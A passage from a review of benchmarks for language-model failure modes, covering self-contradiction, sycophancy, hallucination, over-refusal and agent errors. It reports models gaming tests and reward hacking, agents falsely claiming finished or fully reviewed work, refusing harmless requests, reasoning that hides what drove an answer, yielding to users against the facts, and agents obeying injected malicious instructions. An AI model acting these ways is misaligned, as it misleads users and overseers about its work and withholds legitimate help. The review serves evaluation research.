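They then compared these scores with how often the models repeated mistakes from a physician-validated collection. More consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, even after adjusting for medical knowledge. An increase of 0.1 in adjusted agreement was associated with about 12% higher odds of a mistake. This need not contradict Wu and colleagues' finding that stable answers are more often correct, because they compared answers to different questions, while this result comes from comparing models. Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes on it.

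The result comes from only ten models, and it weakens considerably when one test is removed. In that test, a model gives a correct answer with an incomplete explanation and then assesses it. Many of the medical mistakes are omissions, such as a missing safety warning, so the link may reflect a tolerance for incomplete answers more than consistency in general.

### Contradictions in the input

*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) tested whether models notice contradictions in the information they receive. The researchers gave 16 open models chains of rules of the form "if X₀, then X₁". Given that X₀ holds, the model had to decide whether the last statement in the chain was True, False or Indeterminate. Most models did this almost perfectly with chains of 128 rules. The researchers then used a chain of five rules and added that X₂ was false, although the rules implied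 that it was true. They counted only Indeterminate as correct. The seven models without extended reasoning scored between 0% and 0.3%, and the nine reasoning models scored between 7.5% and 72.5%.

These scores probably exaggerate the failure. True was the correct answer to every problem without a contradiction, so a model that always answered True would get 100% on those problems and 0% on the contradictory ones, which is close to what the seven models did. They also had at most 128 tokens for their answers, while most of the reasoning models had 6,144 or 8,192. The prompt has no instruction to answer Indeterminate when the rules conflict, and in classical logic contradictory premises imply every statement, which makes True defensible. Islam and colleagues acknowledge the last two points. Explaining the label in the prompt and adding problems where a missing fact makes Indeterminate correct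 would make the test fairer.

### Which forms have recent scores

The table lists the newest models with scores in these studies.

| Failure | Source of the test | Newest models with scores |
|---|---|---|
| Two incompatible claims in one answer | Wang and colleagues | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) |
| Different answers to rewordings | Gu and Chen | GPT-5.4 (2026) |
| Reversal across turns without pressure | Dialogue NLI, DECODE and *RankJudge* | None: these test detection, not how often models reverse themselves |
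| Reasoning that does not support the answer | Mancoridis and Hitzig | GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview (late 2025) |
| Rejecting its own output | Mancoridis and Hitzig | GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview (late 2025) |
| Missing a contradiction in the input | Islam and colleagues | Small open models such as Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 (2026) |

GPT-5.4 is the only model with scores on both PatternEval and CRTBench. Without extended reasoning, it contradicted itself in 0.79% of its answers on PatternEval, but it got at least one wording wrong in 13.4% of the families on CRTBench.

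## Sycophancy: agreement where it is not warranted

A sycophantic model can give up a correct answer when a user objects, accept a false claim in a question, echo the user's politics, or tell someone who behaved badly that they did nothing wrong. Researchers have built separate benchmarks for these behaviours, and they disagree about whether the behaviours are one failure or several.

### Dropping a correct answer

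*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro questions on mathematics and medicine, then disputed their answers with rebuttals of four strengths, from a bare denial to an argument with a citation. The models changed a right answer to a wrong one in 14.66% of 15,345 responses, which the paper calls regressive sycophancy, and a wrong answer to a right one in 43.52%, which it calls progressive sycophancy.

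Together these make up the headline rate of 58.19%, so three-quarters of the "sycophancy" were changes from a wrong answer to a right one. Some of those changes may still be deference, if the model accepted the right answer only because the user insisted. But the headline rate is a poor measure of how often models give up a correct answer. The 14.66% figure understates this, because its denominator includes answers that were wrong from the start.

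Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. The user falsely disputes each correct answer, and the model drops 20 of them. The rate at which it drops correct answers is 20/80, or 25%, although dividing by all 100 questions would give 20%. The user also offers the right answer to the 20 questions the model got wrong, and the model accepts 15 of these corrections. The table compares this model with two extreme models that start from the same 80 correct answers.

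| Model | Correct answers dropped | True corrections accepted | Difference between the rates | Correct answers at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model in the example | 20 of 80 (25%) | 15 of 20 (75%) | 50 points | 75 |
| Never changes its answer | 0 of 80 (0%) | 0 of 20 (0%) | 0 points | 80 |
| Always gives in | 80 of 80 (100%) | 20 of 20 (100%) | 0 points | 20 |

A test that contained only false rebuttals would rank the stubborn model first, with a sycophancy rate of 0%, even though it keeps its answer after every true correction. The stubborn model also has the highest final accuracy in this example, but only because four out of five rebuttals are false. If most of them were true, it would do badly. A benchmark needs to report both how often a model changes its answer after false rebuttals and how often it does so after true ones.

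*SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) tests whether models resist incorrect suggestions and whether they accept correct ones. Sinha calls the ability to do both "correction selectivity". The benchmark has 600 multiple-choice items and applies three kinds of pressure, each in three wordings: the user expresses doubt, appeals to an authority or suggests a specific wrong answer. Seven widely used assistants differed substantially in how readily they changed their answers and in how selective they were, and a model that changed its answers readily was not necessarily selective.

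The 600 items share 272 question stems, so the results are less certain than they would be with 600 unrelated questions. Selectivity also depends partly on the model's ability. If a user suggests a right answer and a wrong one with the same phrasing, the model can distinguish them only by checking them against what it has learned.

### Accepting a false premise

*BrokenMath* tests for sycophancy that occurs without pushback from the user, by asking models to prove false theorems. INSAIT, an institute at Sofia University, worked with ETH Zurich to create 504 of these theorems from 2025 mathematics competition problems, and experts checked them. GPT-5 "proved" the false statement in 29% of cases. The rate was higher on harder problems. Better prompts, agent-based reasoning and further training each reduced the rate but did not eliminate the problem.

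A model that tries to prove a false theorem may be going along with the user, or it may not have detected that the theorem is false. The effect of difficulty fits both explanations. Testing each statement twice, once by asking for a proof and once by asking whether it is true, would help to separate them. A model that rejects the statement when asked directly but tries to prove it on request has the relevant knowledge and fails to use it.

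A model's measured rate of sycophancy can depend heavily on whether the benchmark excludes problems the model is not competent enough to handle. *The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning* tested models on generated maths problems that contain a contradiction and measured how often they solved them as if nothing were wrong. GPT-5.2, at high reasoning effort, did so on 36.03% of the problems, and on 70.24% after the exclusion of those for which it was not competent enough. For both figures to hold, the exclusion must have removed almost half of the problems.

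### Mirroring opinions

The 2022 collection of model-written tests by Perez and colleagues, described in the section on building benchmarks, also covers sycophancy. In the sycophancy test, the user states an opinion on a matter with no agreed answer, such as politics, and the model then gives its own opinion. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses this test to compare stages of model training and scores it as the share of responses that match the user's opinion.

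This score includes agreement that would have occurred whatever the user's view. If a model always favours higher tobacco taxes, it will match every user who favours them too. Testers can correct for this by putting each question to two users with opposite views. On a question with two options, a model with a fixed opinion then matches half of the users, so the neutral score is 50%, not zero. When a question has no correct answer, the only evidence of sycophancy is that the model's position moves with the user's, which the "Mirroring" test in Syco-bench, a four-part benchmark, measures.

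### Protecting the user's self-image

People often ask for advice without stating an opinion that a model could copy. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines sycophancy more broadly. Under this definition, a response is socially sycophantic when it excessively protects the user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for a person's desired self-image, either by affirming the user or by avoiding a challenge.

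The benchmark measures three such behaviours against human answers: validating the user's feelings, giving vague guidance, and accepting the user's framing of the situation. An LLM judge, GPT-4o, marks each response as 1 if it shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. The score on a set P of prompts is

S = (1/|P|) × Σₚ (s_model(p) − s_human(p))

A score of zero means that the model affirms users as often as people do. On 3,027 requests for advice, the 11 models validated the user in 72% of responses on average, compared with 22% for people. They avoided direct guidance in 84% of responses, compared with 21% for people, and accepted the user's framing in 88%, compared with 60% for people. Three annotators labelled 450 responses, and the judge matched their majority verdict at least 83% of the time on each behaviour.

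The gaps are large, but Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the human answers are not an ideal standard. Some users may benefit from a sympathetic opening. A second, deliberately harsher comparison uses 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. The researchers chose posts where readers had blamed the writer and took the most popular comments as the human answers. Models protected the writer's face 46 percentage points more than these comments did.

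A model may also defend a writer because its moral standards differ from the forum's. To rule this out, the researchers took 1,591 posts whose writers the forum's readers had judged not to be in the wrong, and had GPT-4o retell each story from the other person's side. The model being tested judges whether the narrator of each version was in the wrong. Someone with consistent standards, whatever they are, should clear only one of the two narrators. The models cleared both in 48% of pairs. Lech Mazur's opposite-narrator test also checks whether models side with whoever tells the story.

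The design is clever because it needs no agreed moral answer, but it has weaknesses. A model that answered at random would clear both narrators in 25% of pairs, so the baseline for the 48% is 25%, not zero. The model must also choose between two verdicts and cannot say that nobody was at fault. A retelling may leave out or soften what the other person did, in which case clearing both narrators could be a fair response to the stories as written. The measure can also understate sycophancy, because it misses models that take the narrator's side without giving an explicit verdict.

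### Yielding over many turns

A model that keeps its position after one objection may change it after the fifth. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) introduced SYCON-Bench, which uses free-form conversations with five turns of pressure. Turn of Flip measures how long a model holds its position, and Number of Flips counts how often it changes sides. A model can flip early but only once, or later but more often. In debates, instructing the model to adopt a third-person perspective reduced sycophancy by up to 63.8%.

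*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) extended the conversations to 25 turns and replaced the script with a second model. This model plays a user who is confidently mistaken, reads each reply and writes a new one-sentence challenge. It picks from 24 tactics, made up of 23 common fallacies and plain disagreement. Claude Sonnet 5 rates how firmly each reply holds the correct position, from 4 down to 0. A score of 0, called a collapse, means that the tested model asserts the false claim as a general truth in its own voice.

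In one conversation, the user believed that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal and maintained this for 11 turns, but agreed with the user on the twelfth. In its written reasoning, the model had described agreeing as a lie and planned to add a correction, but its reply contained none.

The benchmark has 100 questions with a false factual assumption and 100 requests for advice that rest on a stereotype. The table shows the share of conversations in which each commercial model gave in to the user.

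| Model | False facts, by turn 5 | False facts, by turn 25 | Stereotypes, by turn 5 | Stereotypes, by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

A five-turn test would have given GPT-5.6 Terra a perfect score on stereotypes. The rates for false facts include questions that a model got wrong before any pressure, which reflects ignorance rather than sycophancy. Excluding those questions makes little difference for these four models. GPT-5.6 Terra failed to state the correct position at the start on two questions, and without them its rate at turn 25 would be 63 out of 98, or 64%. The exclusion matters more for the small open models in the study. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct got 37 questions wrong at the start, and leaving them out lowers its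 rate from 90% to 84%.

Long conversations also give the judge more chances to make a mistake, since one false alarm ends the run. If the judge wrongly reported a collapse in 1% of replies, it would record a collapse in about 22% of 25-turn conversations even if the model never gave in. A human annotator checked 100 verdicts, half of them collapses, and disagreed with 12. Even if all 12 were false alarms, 38 of the 50 collapses would be real. That is enough to support the large increases in the table, but not to rank Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra on stereotypes, where they are one point apart. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged its own replies.

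Few real users would argue for 25 turns with a new fallacy each time, so these rates do not estimate how often models give in during ordinary use. But they show that a model's resistance to a few objections is poor evidence that it will resist many.

### Other explanations for a change of answer

Most of these tests add text to a question, and added text can affect an answer whether or not it expresses the user's opinion. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) uses probability problems with an added sentence in which the user gives a wrong answer and a reason for it. It notes that, strictly speaking, this test measures how an incorrect suggestion affects performance. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus were among the best models on the plain problems, but they became highly vulnerable to the suggestion when a language model had written the reason. A plausible argument for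 a wrong answer might mislead even a model with no tendency to please users.

The form of the rebuttal also affects the score. SycEval's overall sycophancy rate was 61.75% when the rebuttal came before the model answered and 56.52% when it came afterwards. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of SycEval, objects that the benchmark varies the timing and strength of the rebuttal at once, which makes it harder to attribute a change in the score to either.

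A model can also appear to favour the user because it favours whatever it read most recently, since a user's objection normally comes last. *Not Your Typical Sycophant* (Ben Natan and Tsur, 2026) separates the two effects with a bet. The user and a friend disagree about a fact, and the model has to say who wins. The user is right in half of the prompts and speaks second in half of them. Both claims appear in the same neutral words, so neither has more text or a better argument behind it. The study used 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and ran each prompt 50 times.

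In the first runs, the bet was between two friends of the user, so neither answer favoured the user. Gemini 2.5 and Mistral Large still favoured whichever friend spoke second, by 6.95% and 3.11%. When the user took part in the bet, Gemini wrongly declared the user the winner in 12.5% of runs if the user spoke first and 23.9% if the user spoke second. A test in which the user always speaks last would have produced only the higher figure. Recency doesn't explain all of the bias towards the user. Averaged over all four arrangements, Gemini chose the user in 56% of runs and GPT-4o in 53%, compared with 50% for an unbiased model.

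Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mistral Large leaned against the user, siding with them in 43% and 45% of runs. When the user was wrong, Claude sided with them in only about 3% of runs, but when the user was right, it sided against them in about 17%. Most sycophancy tests would record only the first kind of error.

Ben Natan and Tsur speculate that these two models overcompensate when agreeing with the user would harm someone else. Consistent with this, the bias against the user disappeared when they replaced the bet with the question "Am I right?" However, their significance tests assume that the 20,000 runs per model are independent, although the runs repeat the same 100 questions at a temperature of zero. All four models are also now old.

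### When is it rational to give in?

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) questions whether factual sycophancy has much to do with pleasing the user. Models need to revise their answers when the prompt contains new information, such as a search result. On this view, a sycophantic model treats a user's claim as new information too, but gives it more weight than it deserves.

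Probability theory shows how much weight a claim deserves. Suppose a question has two options and the model is 90% sure of the first, which is odds of 9 to 1. A user who is right 60% of the time on such questions chooses the second. The model should multiply its odds by 40/60, which leaves 6 to 1, or about 86%, so it should keep its answer. If the objection instead comes from a reference work that is right 98% of the time, the odds become 9 × 2/98, or about 0.18 to 1. The model should then be 16% sure of its first answer and should switch. If the user only repeats the objection, the model's confidence should not change, because the repetition contains no new evidence.

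Shapira and colleagues caution that these quantities are usually unknown in a real conversation, and they do not claim that models follow the rule. They tested whether models at least respond to how strong the evidence appears. They took questions that GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 could answer and added a claim for a plausible wrong option. The models followed the claim far more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user, and more often as the source's stated accuracy rose. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly sided with the source.

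In another experiment, the prompt stated that only a private grader would see the answer, so agreeing could not please the user. The user's false claim affected the answer about as much as it did when the user would see the answer.

A model may get a low sycophancy score because it rarely changes its answer, whoever suggests the change. Shapira and colleagues measured how often models adopted a suggested answer, which was right for half of the questions and wrong for the other half. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion far less often than Sonnet 5 did (21% versus 78% of the time), but it also adopted a trustworthy source's suggestion far less often (27% versus 98%). Prompts designed to reduce sycophancy also made models less responsive to credible sources.

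The researchers also set 1,000 weights, out of billions, to zero in two small open models. This reduced sycophancy and left general performance almost intact, but it also made the models less likely to accept true corrections from credible sources. When the researchers searched separately for the weights involved in accepting such corrections, using no examples of sycophancy, they found about a third of the same 1,000.

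One of the study's own results is evidence against the view that sycophancy is mostly misplaced updating. Models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party, so the user does have some special influence. The experiment with the private grader is also less decisive than it looks, because the prompt in both conditions stated that only factual correctness would count, which may have removed much of the pressure to please.

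SPINE provides evidence against the updating view for long conversations. Emotional appeals weakened the model's position in 44.3% of the turns that used them and had the strongest association with yielding of any tactic, even though they give no evidence for the user's claim. Where Tang and colleagues could read a model's reasoning, it still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the collapses they analysed. A model that had revised its answer should not still be stating the old one. They conclude that the models yield to please the user and not from ignorance. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because written reasoning does not always reflect what determined an answer, but the mismatch between the reasoning and the reply is hard to explain as updating.

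The two accounts may apply to different situations. Shapira and colleagues studied multiple-choice questions with one or two claims in the prompt, while Tang and colleagues studied long arguments with a persistent person. The updating view also raises a problem for any benchmark that judges a change of answer by whether the new answer is correct. Shapira and colleagues argue that a model should follow good evidence even when it is misleading. By that standard, it is not a mistake for a model to accept a false claim from an excellent source, and a model that accepts an unsupported claim which turns out to be true is right only by luck. A fair benchmark would therefore vary the quality of the evidence as well as the truth of the claim.

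### One failure or several?

*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers and sorts the behaviours labelled sycophancy into eight types. The table gives the number of papers on each type, and a paper can count towards more than one.

| What the model responds to | Open form | Subtle form |
|---|---|---|
| The user's factual claims | Gives up a correct answer for the user's error (44) | Continues without correcting an error (11) |
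| The user's opinions | Adopts the user's view (30) | Selects or frames evidence to favour it (16) |
| The user's abilities and character | Praises the user (12) | Lowers its standards or defers to the user (1) |
| The user's emotions | Endorses them whether or not they are warranted (11) | Avoids feedback that might cause discomfort (5) |

Research has concentrated on the type of sycophancy that is easiest to score. Ye and colleagues place SycEval in that type alone. If the eight types count as the forms of sycophancy, SycEval covers one of eight, which is a content coverage of 12.5%.

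They also asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Although 94.3% of the experts agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, they disagreed about what it includes. A single expert's ratings had a reliability of only 0.184, where 1 would mean perfect agreement, while the average over all the experts had a reliability of 0.960. The group therefore produces a stable ranking of behaviours, even though individual experts differ on which ones count as sycophantic. The experts disagreed less about sycophancy towards a user's claims and opinions, where open and subtle forms averaged 1.13 and 1.20. For behaviour towards the user as a person, open flattery and validation averaged 1.15, while subtle forms averaged only 0.14, close to neutral.

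Disagreement about a word does not show that the behaviours are unrelated. Ye and colleagues offer more direct evidence, noting that Gemini is the most sycophantic model on SycEval and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT. However, SycEval tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, while ELEPHANT tested Gemini 1.5 Flash. SycEval also ranks models by a total that consists mostly of changes from wrong answers to right ones. The reversal may be real, but these results are weak evidence for it.

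Syco-bench avoids this problem by running all of its tests on the same models. Besides mirroring, it measures whether a model sides with the user over a friend, rates an idea more highly when it is the user's, and plays along with delusional statements. Syco-bench describes the relationships between the four scores as generally weak, and *PARROT* (2025), which introduces another sycophancy benchmark, puts the correlations below 0.3. According to Syco-bench, either the tests capture separate behaviours or some of them do not measure sycophancy well. The weak correlations could also be due to chance. With 15 models, for example, an observed correlation of 0.3 would have a 95% interval from about −0.25 to 0.70.

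Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, looked for the behaviours inside the models. They compared sycophantic agreement, in which a model repeats a user's false claim, with genuine agreement, in which it repeats a true one, and with exaggerated praise. They used only questions to which the model knew the answer. For each behaviour, they averaged the model's internal activations over examples with the behaviour and over examples without it. The difference between the averages gives a direction, w, which they could add to the activations h while the model was writing:

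h′ = h + αw

A positive α should increase the behaviour and a negative α should reduce it. If all three behaviours came from a single tendency to agree, changing one should change the others. In Qwen3-30B, adding the direction for sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour by an average of 16.6 percentage points across the model's layers, but changed neither of the other two by more than 1.0. The behaviours were less separate in Llama-3.1-8B, where the direction for praise changed praise by 38.8 points and another behaviour by 7.9.

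Genuine and sycophantic agreement can look identical in text, but they differ in a model's activations. The activation directions for the two were almost the same in the early layers and diverged only in the later ones. The separation between agreement and praise also held on SYCON-Bench, where adding the direction for sycophantic agreement made the model yield earlier but had no effect on praise.

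These results come from open models and mostly from simple sums and facts, and Vennemeyer and colleagues had no realistic benchmark for praise. Shapira and colleagues reached a compatible result with a different method. They removed weights to reduce factual sycophancy, and this had no consistent effect on excessive praise of a user's work or on social sycophancy. Even within factual sycophancy, results can differ with the kind of pressure. *Position: Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* introduces EduFrameTrap, a benchmark for tutoring, and reports that models that resist a misleading change of context can still give in when a student cites their notes or begs not to be told they are wrong.

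The main argument for treating sycophancy as one failure is that its forms may share a cause. In the survey by Ye and colleagues, 88.7% of the experts agreed that training on human preferences is the primary cause. Cheng and colleagues found that the datasets used for such training reward social sycophancy, and *The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning* reports that this training also makes models more likely to go along with contradictory maths problems. Behaviours with separate internal directions could still increase together if the same training rewards all of them.

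If so, models that show more of one form of sycophancy should also show more of the others, unless developers have trained against only some forms. Ye and colleagues think developers have done this. Developers now explicitly aim to make models resist false corrections, but they have incentives to make models warm and validating. OpenAI reported changes intended to reduce sycophancy when it released GPT-5, yet the model remained substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT's requests for advice.

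## Other failure modes, with and without a benchmark of their own

Researchers have named many failures besides loops, order effects, contradiction and sycophancy. Some of these have a benchmark with scores for the newest models, while others have only a few studies of older models.

### False statements and the missing "I don't know"

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) supplies the newest scores for both confident false statements and failures to say "I don't know". It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. One asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8, so a grading model marks "25" as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect. The tested model cannot search for answers and is told that abstaining is better than being wrong.

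The main score is an index from −100 to 100:

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Here c, p and i are the numbers of correct, partially correct and incorrect answers, and a is the number of abstentions. A wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, so guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more than 50% likely to be right. Most tests reward any guess. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) examines four benchmarks, none of which gives credit for abstaining. On a question with four options, a random guess scores 0.25 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero.

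When the AA-Omniscience benchmark launched in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index, 4.8. When GPT-5.5 was new, Artificial Analysis, which runs the benchmark, listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 33. The latest results on the company's *AA-Omniscience* page are undated but include GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026. Astra leads with 44, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 43.

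Much of this rise seems to come from greater knowledge and little of it from better judgement about when to abstain. The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of questions a model did not get right that it answered incorrectly:

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Fable 5.1 answered 67% of the questions correctly, so its index of 43 implies that it answered about 24% incorrectly. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get right, is therefore roughly 73%. Claude 4.1 Opus answered 36% correctly and, by the same calculation, 31% incorrectly, for a hallucination rate of about 49%. The newer model makes fewer false statements overall, but it is more likely to give a wrong answer when it lacks the right one. The comparison is not exact, since the questions Fable 5.1 did not get right are probably harder. A low hallucination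 rate is also not enough to show that a model is good, since the lowest, 1%, belongs to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably abstains on almost everything it does not know.

*AbstentionBench* (2025) tests whether models abstain when a question has no direct answer. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), which runs it on 8,220 prompts, lists six reasons why a question may be unanswerable: it lacks necessary context, nobody knows the answer, it contains a false premise, it is subjective, its intent is ambiguous, or the answer has changed since training. About 55% of the prompts are answerable, so a model cannot do well by always abstaining. AA-Omniscience tests a seventh case, in which an answer exists but the model has not learned it. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models with questions about things that do not exist. It also cites AbstentionBench's finding that training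 models to reason makes them worse at abstaining.

Invented software packages are a narrower kind of false statement and are easy to check. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five models and found that 3.63% to 5.02% of the packages they mentioned did not exist, depending on the model. The lowest rate was roughly the same as that of the best model of 2024 (3.59%). GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per package mentioned but the lowest rate per response, mainly because it refused 31.51% of the prompts.

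### Refusal of harmless requests

The usual benchmarks for over-refusal are OR-Bench and XSTest, which consist of safe requests that sound dangerous. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses 962 prompts from OR-Bench and 214 from XSTest. A language model labels each reply as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, and both kinds of refusal count as failures.

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran six models on prompts from ten public benchmarks and found the classic over-refusal sets close to saturated. On a harder set, OR-Bench-Hard, Claude Opus 5 still refused 6.2% of prompts in August 2026, and a separate safety classifier blocked another 17.4%. The user gets no help in either case, so a test that counted only the model's own refusals would miss most of these failures.

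### Gaming a test's scoring

A model games a test, which researchers also call reward hacking, when it earns a high score without doing the work the score is meant to measure. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks and judges whether the submitted solution exploits them. In its August 2026 results, Kimi K2.5 cheated least often (20.8%) and Claude Opus 4.6 most often (76.1%). Five of the seven agents cheated more than half the time. A prompt that stressed validity reduced the rate by only 6.21 percentage points.

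*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports much lower rates, from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The difference probably comes from the choice of tasks rather than from Claude becoming so much more dishonest between versions 4.5 and 4.6. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) supports this explanation, since its automatic check flagged most runs on a test of function calling, while no agent cheated in any run on AIME 2025. Any reported rate therefore applies to the tasks used to measure it.

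*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) goes too far in concluding that recent Claude models no longer have the problem that early users reported. Its study of 20 coding tasks used Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline, and *Open-Endedness Bench* found problems in two newer models. Claude Opus 5 wrote training data from test items in four cases, and Claude Fable 5 used a wider range of tricks, including reporting a score on part of a test as the score on all of it.

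### False claims of finished work

An agent, a model that uses software tools to do a task, may report work that it did not do. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, September 2026) introduced OverclaimBench to measure this. Its five items are file reviews, such as a security audit of a billing service. The agent is prompted to review the files and explain how it scoped its review. All the files fit within the model's input limit.

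A program checks which files the agent opened. This check is lenient, because a file counts as read if the agent received a single line found only in that file. If the agent missed any files, an LLM judge reads the agent's report and decides whether it admitted the gap, left it out or falsely claimed a full review. The last two count as misleading.

Agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs across 12 models. Of those incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading. The rate ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Opus 5 misled only by falsely claiming a full review. Grok-4.6 made that claim in 9.8% of its incomplete runs, but more often it misled by not mentioning the missed files (65.9%).

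Each review also had planted defects for the agent to find. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, 76.8%, but their users had been warned. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to demand thorough reading, partly because simpler file collections did not reliably produce the failure. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus. The rates are therefore probably higher than in everyday use.

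OverclaimBench covers one form of the failure, falsely claiming to have read something. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes others. In one case, an agent updated one form and reported "All changes are in place", although other controls on the same page still lacked the requested change. In *AgentSWE* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for a program whose final version it had never run. None of the 21 reports in that study that admitted partial completion or failure contradicted the record, so only the claims of success needed checking.

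*CodeActionBench* (2026) covers 75 attempts in which GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot. Astra falsely reported success in three of its 20 failed attempts (15.0%), compared with 34.2% and 26.8% for two other setups. With so few failures, Astra's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%.

### Switching language unprompted

A model sometimes answers entirely in a language the user did not ask for, or switches to one partway through. *OLA* (2026) also found switches inside single words. The Language Confusion Benchmark (Marchisio et al., 2024) tests whether a model replies in the requested language.

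Later studies score this failure in incompatible ways. *TLPO* (2026) defines the "word pass rate" as the share of words that use the right language's characters. *AdaMame* (2026) defines it as the share of texts in which every word is in the right language, after excluding texts with whole lines in the wrong one. Suppose a model writes 100 Korean answers of 200 words each, and every answer contains one Chinese word. Its word pass rate is 99.5% by the *TLPO* definition and 0% by the *AdaMame* one.

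The most recent detailed results on models switching languages come from Shafique and Marchisio (2026), in *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*. They gave eight open models, none newer than 2025, maths problems in eight languages and told them to reason and answer in the language of the problem. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answered 98.1% of the easiest Bengali problems in Bengali, but only 0.5% at the next level of difficulty. Its accuracy rose slightly between the two levels, from 47.5% to 50.9%, so accuracy alone would not reveal the switch.

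It is less clear whether a switch of language in the reasoning matters. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking never reasoned in Arabic, yet for all eight languages, at least 90% of its final answers to the hardest problems were in the right language. A user who reads only the answer is not affected, but one who wants to check the reasoning may be unable to.

### Wording, lost instructions, hidden reasons and omissions

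A model is sensitive to wording if its answer changes when someone phrases the same request differently. CRTBench, described in the section on contradiction, tests this with logic questions that allow only three answers, so its scores are weak evidence of how a model handles different phrasings of a request for advice.

A model loses an instruction when it ignores a requirement from earlier in a conversation. A typical test spreads requirements over many turns (20 in the one Kutomanov reviewed) and checks how many the model still meets.

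A model's stated reasoning can also misrepresent the real basis of its answer. A model may change its answer to C because the prompt hints that C is right, but never mention the hint in its written reasoning. This is hard to test because the tester has to establish what influenced the answer, for example by removing the hint and asking again. In 2025, Arcuschin and colleagues looked for such hidden influences with their reversed yes-or-no questions.

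Omission means leaving out a detail the user required. Among specialised tests of related problems, IatroBench measures missing medical advice, and HalOmi (2023), cited in *HalluScore* (2026), covers detecting omissions in machine translation. For ordinary requests, IFScale (2025) still provides the clearest evidence.

Agents also omit required steps. *MANTRA* (2026) ran six models on 285 tasks with set procedures, and 76% of the 10,895 failed checks involved a missing required call or step. This figure probably overstates omission, because a call with the wrong details also counts as missing. It is a share of failures, so it does not show how often agents omit a step.

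### Failures that recur in agents

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) combines the findings of 27 papers covering 19 benchmarks. It merges more than 60 named error categories into six groups. Five cover failures of agents, and one covers faults in the benchmarks themselves.

- **Faulty tool calls.** Agents invent function names, supply the wrong arguments or repeat calls needlessly. They are now good at choosing a tool for a single step but do worse when they have to keep track of changes over several turns. If a user leaves out a required value, models tend to make one up instead of asking, which resembles the failure to say "I don't know".
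- **Plans that break constraints.** A travel plan may fit the budget but not the dates. On TravelPlanner, GPT-4 produced a fully valid plan only 0.6% of the time in 2024, although it met individual constraints far more often. The o1-preview model later reached about 10%, and the best system with an external checker reached about 65%.
- **Losing track in long tasks.** In a 2025 study of web agents, success fell from 40–50% on short versions of a task to below 10% when the task came after a long history. The agents mostly forgot the goal and got stuck repeating actions.
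- **Poor coordination between agents.** In a 2025 analysis of more than 200 tasks, about 42% of failures came from unclear roles or system design, 37% from misunderstandings between agents and 21% from poor checking of the result.
- **Harmful actions.** Even the safest agent in ToolEmu (2023) made potentially severe mistakes in 23.9% of cases, often after guessing what a vague instruction meant. In InjecAgent (2024), GPT-4 obeyed malicious instructions hidden in outside content about 24% of the time, and about 47% when the attack was stronger.

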